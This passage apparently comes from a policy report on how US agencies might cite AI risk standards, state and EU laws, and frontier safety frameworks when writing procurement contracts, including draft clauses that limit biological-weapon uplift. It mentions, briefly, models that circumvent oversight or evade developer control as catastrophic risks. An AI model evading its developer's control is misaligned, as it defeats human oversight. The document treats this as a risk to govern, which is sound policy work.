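GSA's clause uses the AI RMF for its vocabulary, but lawmakers have given general standards a larger role. Colorado offered companies a legal defence for following one, and California makes frontier developers explain how they use them. European officials examined ISO/IEC 42001 and decided they needed a different standard, while Illinois has turned to independent audits. A federal agency could copy any of these approaches in a contract, but they differ greatly in how much they rely on the standard's wording.

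### Colorado's defence, and its repeal

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It required companies to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", or unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system.

The act also gave them an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving additional facts, even if the accusation is true. To use it, a company had to discover the violation, for example through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and cure it. It also had to show that it was "otherwise in compliance with" a recognised risk framework. Dhiman notes that the act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

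That wording suits ISO/IEC 42001 fairly well, because the standard has requirements and a company could offer its certificate as evidence. It suits the AI RMF badly, because NIST lets organisations select from the 72 subcategories and a court would have had to decide how many were enough. This vagueness would probably have hurt the company, since a defendant has to prove an affirmative defence. In a contract, however, vague wording usually helps the contractor, because the government has to prove the breach.

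This defence would work poorly for catastrophic risks, because a company can correct a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants it rejected, but it can't reverse the harm from a pandemic.

No company could use the act's defence, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. The start date had already moved from February to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored it, told CBS News that the earlier law was "pretty aggressive".

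Colorado's new law covers automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In their place, the law provides for disclosures to consumers, explanations after an adverse decision, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending legal challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

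Colorado replaced a general duty to manage risks well with specific requirements. An official does not need to consult NIST or ISO standards to check whether a rejected tenant received an explanation. Neither version of the law would have covered the example contractor's unreleased model, because the model makes no decisions about consumers.

### Texas and the Generative AI Profile

Texas kept a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review process and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework also qualifies, so a company could try to rely on ISO/IEC 42001.

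Unlike the AI RMF, the profile covers biological weapons. But organisations can choose among its suggested actions, so two companies could both claim substantial compliance even if one had carried out all of them and the other had carried out sixty.

The act's prohibitions limit the defence much more. They mostly cover intentional acts, such as developing a system to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes. The example contractor didn't intend its next model to help anyone build a weapon, so it would be unlikely to violate the act or need the defence.

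The Texas act refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a new version would change what a defendant has to show, even if the state legislature did not vote on the change.

### SB 53 treats standards as an ingredient

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals much more directly with catastrophic risk. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework".

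The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name the AI RMF, AI 800-1 or ISO/IEC 42001, or require a developer to adopt any of their particular provisions.

The example contractor could write that it organises its risk work around NIST's four functions and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its chatbot. This would probably answer the first item, but readers would learn almost nothing about how the company handles a dangerous model.

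SB 53 can afford to be undemanding here because the other nine items don't depend on the first. They include:

- thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
- a review of both before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
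- security for unreleased model weights;
- risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

The statute also defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The listed ways include giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon and evading the developer's control. A developer therefore can't leave loss of control out of its framework just because NIST and ISO barely address it.

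For the example contractor, the most important difference from the GSA clause is that SB 53 applies to its model even before anyone has bought it. The contractor must explain how it manages risks from using that model internally and regularly send summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. A federal agency wouldn't automatically receive these summaries, but it could require copies in its contract.

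SB 53 still lets the developer choose its thresholds. The contractor could comply by publishing its lax rule, but biologists, journalists and contracting officers could read it and object. After publishing the rule, the contractor would have to follow it or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets an outside document replace its own terms only for reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead, if it finds that document's reporting requirements substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. California gives developers 15 days to report most of these incidents. The AI RMF and AI 800-1 set no deadline, so neither looks likely to qualify.

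### Why Europe did not settle for ISO/IEC 42001

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. Article 17 lists what that system must include, such as procedures for testing and for reporting serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001, published only months before the Act took effect, seemed an obvious candidate for meeting this requirement. European standards bodies also prefer to build on international standards, much as American agencies must prefer consensus standards.

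Officials read this standard so closely because EU law gives certain standards legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to draft a standard for part of a law, then reviews the draft against the legal text. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with that part of the law, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that authorities then bear the burden of proving that the company has not complied.

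The European Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned" with the quality management system the EU AI Act requires. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest explanation. It presents the scientists' views, which are not necessarily the Commission's official position.

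Their main objection is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the EU AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, so the difference is partly one of emphasis.

A second objection is that existing standards focus on the organisation, while the act regulates products. A company might have excellent procedures and still sell a system that rejects qualified job applicants. The Joint Research Centre therefore wanted standards to cover a system from conception through monitoring after release.

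Another problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers leave out controls. A newsletter post by adamleonsmith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a standard for the AI Act may not allow providers to make such arbitrary decisions. A provider has to meet every legal requirement that applies to it, whatever the result of its own risk assessment.

The standards committee reached a similar conclusion about two other standards, on risk management and trustworthiness. In September 2024, ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation, reported that the committee had declined to develop them jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". The committee also adopted a proposal for a separate quality-management standard, which became the draft standard prEN 18286.

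### What the new standard changes

In CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, whereas a quality system normally helps a company satisfy its customers consistently. The company must identify those requirements, plan how to meet them, and keep checking that it meets them after it sells the system. An annex links the standard's clauses to the provisions of the act.

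A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't have to start again to meet the draft standard. The draft includes a table showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, and the law firm CMS expects most organisations to be able to adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them. The European objection was to relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone. The Joint Research Centre found some of its clauses relevant and suggested that the new standard could refer to them.

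CEN and CENELEC approved this standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it as EN 18286:2026 by the end of July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, so providers that follow it now have a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the decision's effective date.

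The duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to the late arrival of standards. An agency that hopes NIST or ISO will soon supply the missing text for frontier models could face a similar delay.

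The legal effect of EN 18286 is limited to Article 17 of the EU AI Act, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". Other standards will cover subjects such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity. In most cases, the provider will check its own quality system. The act requires an outside body to assess the quality system only for some AI systems, mainly in biometric identification.

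EN 18286 is not a safety standard for frontier models either. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies left out the EU AI Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for those obligations, but the code doesn't carry the same presumption of conformity. An American agency that replaced "ISO/IEC 42001" with "EN 18286" in its contract would get a stricter quality system for products such as hiring software, but the contract would still set no limit on a model's help with biological weapons.

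The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could also mislead a contracting officer, because its number starts with "EN", as EN 18286 does. Those letters only mean that the European standards bodies adopted the text. ISO/IEC 42001 is not part of the harmonisation process for the AI Act, so a certificate against the European edition doesn't provide the legal presumption that EN 18286 does.

### Illinois and California turn to auditors

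Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which makes the state less dependent on the companies' own accounts. ISO/IEC 42001 certification, by contrast, is voluntary, and the company chooses its scope.

A federal agency relying on such an audit needs to know which models it covers and what the auditor checked the developer against. An audit against the developer's own framework would have the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the example contractor's lax threshold would pass. If the agency wrote its own threshold into the contract, it could ask the same auditor to check that too, avoiding a second visit.

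California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. The registry helps buyers identify auditors, but it does not define what makes a model safe, and a listing alone does not show that an auditor can judge a study of biological misuse.

### The more a standard replaces, the more its wording matters

The five questions show how differently these laws divide the work between the statute, the standard and the company:

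| Question | Colorado's 2024 act | Texas's HB 149 | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hazards? | Algorithmic discrimination | Mainly intentional harms, such as encouraging crime | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights from high-risk systems |
| What is unacceptable? | Discrimination the act forbids | A use the act prohibits | A result above the developer's threshold | Failure to meet the act's requirements |
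| What must happen? | The company cures the violation to use the defence | The company can cure the violation after notice | The developer follows its published framework | The provider corrects, withdraws or recalls the system |
| Who checks? | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general, with reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Mostly the provider, with supervision by authorities |
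| Which edition? | The latest | The latest | The developer chooses its standards | EN 18286:2026 |

A standard's exact wording matters least under California's SB 53, which requires developers to describe their thresholds even if the AI RMF is vague about them. The wording matters more in Colorado and Texas, where following the standard is one condition of a defence against liability, though the statutes themselves define the violations.

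The European approach is the strictest. Under the presumption of conformity, a company that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement, so any gap in the standard could become a gap in the law. For this reason, the Joint Research Centre insisted that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot serve this purpose. That rule would exclude the AI RMF and AI 800-1 regardless of what they recommend. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but their content fell short.

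A federal contract that defines an "adequate" safety framework as one that meets a named standard uses that standard as European law does. The agency would be relying on the standard instead of its own judgement, usually without first comparing the standard with its own requirements clause by clause, as the Commission did. It could make that comparison in a short annex to the contract, listing each requirement beside the provision of the standard that meets it.

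For the example contractor, the first row might require the company to look for ways its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The agency could enter the Generative AI Profile or AI 800-1 beside it. The next row might require the company to hold back any model that gives novices meaningful help making one. None of the three documents has such a provision, so the agency would have to write the limit itself.

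The Joint Research Centre accepts that a standard can't fix accuracy thresholds for every system, but wants companies to show that the thresholds they choose are "demonstrably appropriate". When nobody can agree on a number, an agency could similarly let the contractor propose its biological threshold and require it to prove, before signing the contract, that a model just below that threshold would not give novices meaningful help. The contractor whose volunteers had completed most of the steps would find that very hard to prove.

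## What frontier safety frameworks contain that the general standards lack

An agency that wants its contract to limit a model's dangerous capabilities can start from the thresholds that most frontier developers have already published in their safety frameworks. The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, SaferAI (a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management) and other organisations, covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were among the longest-standing in October 2025. Besides ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, the researchers used ISO/IEC Guide 51, on writing safety into standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

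They exclude ISO/IEC 42001, so their criticisms of "standards" don't automatically apply to it. Many probably still apply, since ISO/IEC 42001 refers companies to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on risk.

Frontier safety frameworks contain thresholds, named hazards and triggers for further testing, all of which the general standards lack. The standards call for reasons behind each threshold, a link between test results and the likelihood and severity of harm, and a decision about the residual risk, which developers often leave out of their frameworks.

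### From risk criteria to treatment

Under the standards, a company begins by setting risk criteria, which in some industries are numerical. In aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flight by a single aircraft.

Frontier developers mostly define a risk threshold by describing a scenario, and they rarely explain why they chose that threshold. Anthropic, one of the more open companies, explains that it loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It is also unclear whether levels with the same number represent the same risk. Anthropic's fourth level for weapons and its fourth level for automated AI research could differ greatly in how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill.

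ISO 31000 doesn't give a number either. The aviation figure comes from a regulator that could draw on decades of flying, and nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. But a developer can explain how it chose its threshold and how uncertain that threshold is, and an agency needs that explanation to tell a cautious threshold from a lax one.

The next step is to identify risks. Under the standards, a company does this by examining possible sources, events, effects on different groups and the limits of its own knowledge. Developers mostly start from a fixed list of hazards. OpenAI adds a hazard to its list if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In a contract, a fixed list prevents a developer from overlooking a listed hazard such as biological weapons, but it may leave nobody looking for dangers that aren't on it.

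Standards also differ on what "risk" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes opportunities as well as harm. ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An agency worried about catastrophes should use the ISO 14971 definition, because under ISO 31000 a developer could also count a delayed product launch as a risk.

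Frontier developers analyze risk mainly by testing their models. Anthropic makes an initial assessment and follows it with a more thorough one where appropriate, while Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability before it tests in depth. Google tries to test the model with the software and other aids that real users would probably add. Ziosi and colleagues found little like this in the general standards.

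The standards give better guidance on interpreting test results. If volunteers complete 60% of a laboratory task with a model and 20% without it, a developer can compare that difference with its threshold and do no further analysis. Under ISO 31000, it would also consider how much more likely an attack becomes, how much harm it could do, and how well the existing safeguards work. The medical standard adds a useful rule that a manufacturer may reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create a hazard. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with others to decide how much testing they need, but it is unclear whether they examine the differences as carefully.

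Risk evaluation means comparing the results with the criteria and deciding what to do. Meta links its thresholds directly to stopping development, withholding the model or releasing it. ISO 31000's options are looser and include taking no further action. But Guide 51 has the company evaluate the risk before and after it applies safeguards. Microsoft does this, but most of the other frameworks don't clearly separate the two evaluations. Without the second one, a company can take the fact that it installed a filter as proof that the filter works.

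Finally, the company treats the risk. The frameworks list safeguards that AI risk standards rarely mention, such as misuse filters, and staged releases that give the outside world time to prepare. Guide 51 ranks protective measures, with safe design first, then guards, then information for users. For a chatbot, that order would favour training the model without dangerous knowledge over adding a filter, and a filter over a warning in the terms of service.

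The standards also have the company decide whether the residual risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't. Meta assesses residual risk before deployment, and Microsoft considers whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh that risk. OpenAI is unusual in explaining how it will select safeguards and establish that they are sufficient.

### How independent graders rate the frameworks

The frameworks also lose marks for the missing reasons and links to risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria for SaferAI. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Two researchers gave the initial scores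 and two others reviewed them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a panel instead. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. FLI took its indicators for that area from SaferAI, but each panel member decided how much weight to give each one.

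Five companies with published frameworks appear in both:

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | FLI grade for safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The median score in SaferAI's assessment was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. No company defined its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none set a strict numerical standard for safeguards on a released model, such as the share of attacks that may get past them. Commitments to stop were also weak. OpenAI and xAI both scored 50% on that criterion, although xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

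These percentages look worse than they should because SaferAI measured a young field against practices from aviation and nuclear power. It took its criteria from a proposal that three of the graders had co-written. The graders also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The scores are still useful because readers can check them against the quotation and reasoning that SaferAI published for each one.

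A bigger limitation for an agency is that SaferAI graded whether a commitment exists, not its quality, so the example contractor's lax threshold would still earn credit. FLI's reviewers could consider quality, but they relied mainly on public information and couldn't verify what the companies told them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but calls their effectiveness uncertain. One reason is the lack of standardised external audits.

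The frameworks also change quickly. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps towards structured frameworks. By summer 2026, its reviewers were more worried about companies backtracking. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

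SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI also says that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards and now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of these reports. An agency might reasonably prefer either version, so its contract should name the one it wants.

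### The five questions side by side

| Document | Which hazards? | What is unacceptable? | What must then happen? | Who checks, and on what evidence? | Which edition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF with its Generative AI Profile | Twelve risks, including weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control | A risk above the developer's own tolerance | The developer can halt, add safeguards or accept the risk | The developer's staff or outside assessors, using the developer's records | Version 1.0 (2023), now under revision, and the 2024 profile |
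| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse, including biological, chemical and cyber | Added risk above the developer's own tolerance | The developer can change, delay or justify the release, and should adjust or halt development if the risk of theft has grown | The developer, using records that an outsider could examine | Second public draft (January 2025) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Foreseeable misuse, with no weapons named | A risk outside the company's own criteria | The company treats the risk, and its managers accept what remains | Internal auditors, plus a certification body if the company wants a certificate | 2023 |
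| A typical frontier framework | Two to four named hazards, usually including weapons and cyberattacks | A capability above the company's threshold, usually described in words | The company applies stated safeguards and often holds back the release until they work | The company's senior staff, using its own tests, with limited outside review | Whichever version the company has in force |

A frontier framework could give a drafter the hazards and the duty to hold back a release, AI 800-1 could give the test records, and ISO/IEC 42001 could give the outside auditor. But the company sets the limit in all four rows, so the agency would still need another source for the limit.

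### Documents meant to close the gap

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 mainly for developers of the largest models. Under Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, it recommends that developers set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks and consider those thresholds in major decisions about whether to proceed.

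A contract could cite the Berkeley profile by title and version, but it would have to turn the profile's recommendations into requirements. The developer would still choose its own thresholds unless the agency supplied them. Because the profile is academic guidance and not the product of a standards body, the FAR's preference for consensus standards probably wouldn't support an agency's decision to use it. Dhiman mentions a similar community proposal for AI agents.

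*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by SaferAI's Siméon Campos and five co-authors, makes a more demanding proposal and supplied the criteria for SaferAI's grades. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, a developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator (a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score) and one for a key control indicator (a measure of how well a safeguard works). If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguard must reach the second. If it can't, the developer pauses development or deployment until it can.

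A developer's risk tolerance determines how strong its safeguards must be at a given level of capability. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that without safeguards, the chance would be 1 in 100 for a model with a certain test score. The safeguards therefore have to stop at least 99% of would-be attackers, since 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

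The developer must be careful about what it measures, because a filter that blocks 99% of attempts won't stop 99% of attackers, who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The original estimate of 1 in 100 is also very uncertain. Even so, this method is much better for an agency than an unexplained threshold, because the agency can challenge each number separately.

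The framework in Campos et al. is a research proposal, so contractors cannot be certified against it. An agency would do better to copy its paired thresholds and duty to pause into the contract than to cite the paper. To fill in the numbers, the agency could draw on *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a procedure for turning companies' differently worded thresholds into minimum numerical standards and lists the evidence an auditor would need for each. That paper does not provide a final set of validated numbers.

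Commercial standards are easier to cite because a contractor can buy an assessment. AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, requires guardrails against catastrophic misuse, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it names this hazard, and an assessor can test whether the guardrails hold. But the requirement applies to the product the customer uses, so it wouldn't cover the example contractor's unreleased model.

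*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to recognise effective private standards in their purchasing requirements. Trout has an interest in that advice because he works for the company that issues AIUC-1. The advice has a good precedent, though, in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity. The report also says that ordinary insurance can't cover the risks of weapons and loss of control alone, and suggests special institutions for them, such as government backstops and a mutual insurer for frontier developers. An agency shouldn't assume that a standard built for insuring everyday AI agents will be enough for those risks.

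STAR for AI is an assurance programme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. To reach its second level, a company needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored self-assessment of its AI controls. A contract could require that level, and a contracting officer could check it in the Alliance's public registry. The agency would learn more about the contractor's security and data controls, but it would still be relying on a certificate that sets no limit on dangerous capabilities.

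### Three ways to write the clause

The civilian agency can now choose among three ways of citing a standard. Suppose the example contractor's test task has ten steps. Untrained volunteers complete seven on average with the new model, and a comparison group with only a search engine completes three. Nobody reaches the contractor's own threshold of completing all ten.

**A general standard alone.** The agency could write:

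> The contractor shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for every general-purpose AI model it develops.

The contractor can still add its filter, accept the remaining risk and release the model, as it could under the AI RMF or AI 800-1. Nobody outside the company has to judge whether ten steps out of ten is a sensible threshold or whether the filter works, and the agency may never see the results.

**A general standard plus a frontier annex.** The agency keeps the first clause and adds its own limit:

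> Before releasing a general-purpose AI model, the contractor shall have an agency-approved laboratory measure how much the model helps untrained volunteers with a harmless substitute for making a biological weapon, compared with tools available on 1 January 2025. If the model raises the volunteers' average by more than two steps out of ten, the contractor shall not release it until the laboratory finds that safeguards have brought the increase within that limit. The contractor shall send the agency all results within 72 hours of receiving them.

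The model raises the average by four steps, so the contractor must withhold it. The laboratory then repeats the test with the safeguards working, as Guide 51's second evaluation would require. ISO/IEC 42001 supports the annex if the contractor's management system covers it.

This wording still has a serious gap. If 29 of 30 volunteers gained nothing from the model and one went from three steps to all ten, the average would rise by only 7 ÷ 30, or about 0.23 steps. The model would pass even though it had helped a novice complete the whole task. The agency should add a second limit for the best performer.

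Even an improved annex would leave the choice of limit open to question, because nobody can show exactly how many deaths a limit of two steps prevents. The laboratory may also fail to draw out the model's full ability. Cyberattacks and loss of control would need their own tests and limits. Those for loss of control would be harder to write because there is little good text to copy. SaferAI's median score for companies' measures against it was only 6%.

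For other parts of the annex, the agency can borrow from the frameworks that scored best. SaferAI gave Anthropic full marks for specifying how often it tests, G42 90% for its security goals, and OpenAI 90% for its methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Enforcement would still be limited. If the contractor released the model anyway, the agency could end the contract and claim damages but might not be able to get the model withdrawn.

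**A certificate accepted for governance only.** Here the contractor's safety framework still gets a separate review, and the contract binds the contractor to the version that passes:

> The contractor shall follow the version of its safety framework that the agency approved on signature. The agency may accept an accredited ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certificate only as evidence of governance.

The reviewer rejects the ten-step threshold. If the contractor lowers it to five steps, the agency approves the new version, and both sides sign, the contractor must apply the safeguards the framework attaches to that threshold, because its volunteers reached seven.

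Approving the contractor's own framework takes less drafting than writing an annex, and the contractor can propose thresholds that suit its tests. But the contractor still runs those tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The yearly auditors may sample other decisions and wouldn't normally repeat a biological test. If the framework lets the contractor relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model without them, the contractor could do so without changing the approved version. The reviewer should look for such a provision before signing and remove it or require the agency's consent each time the contractor uses it.
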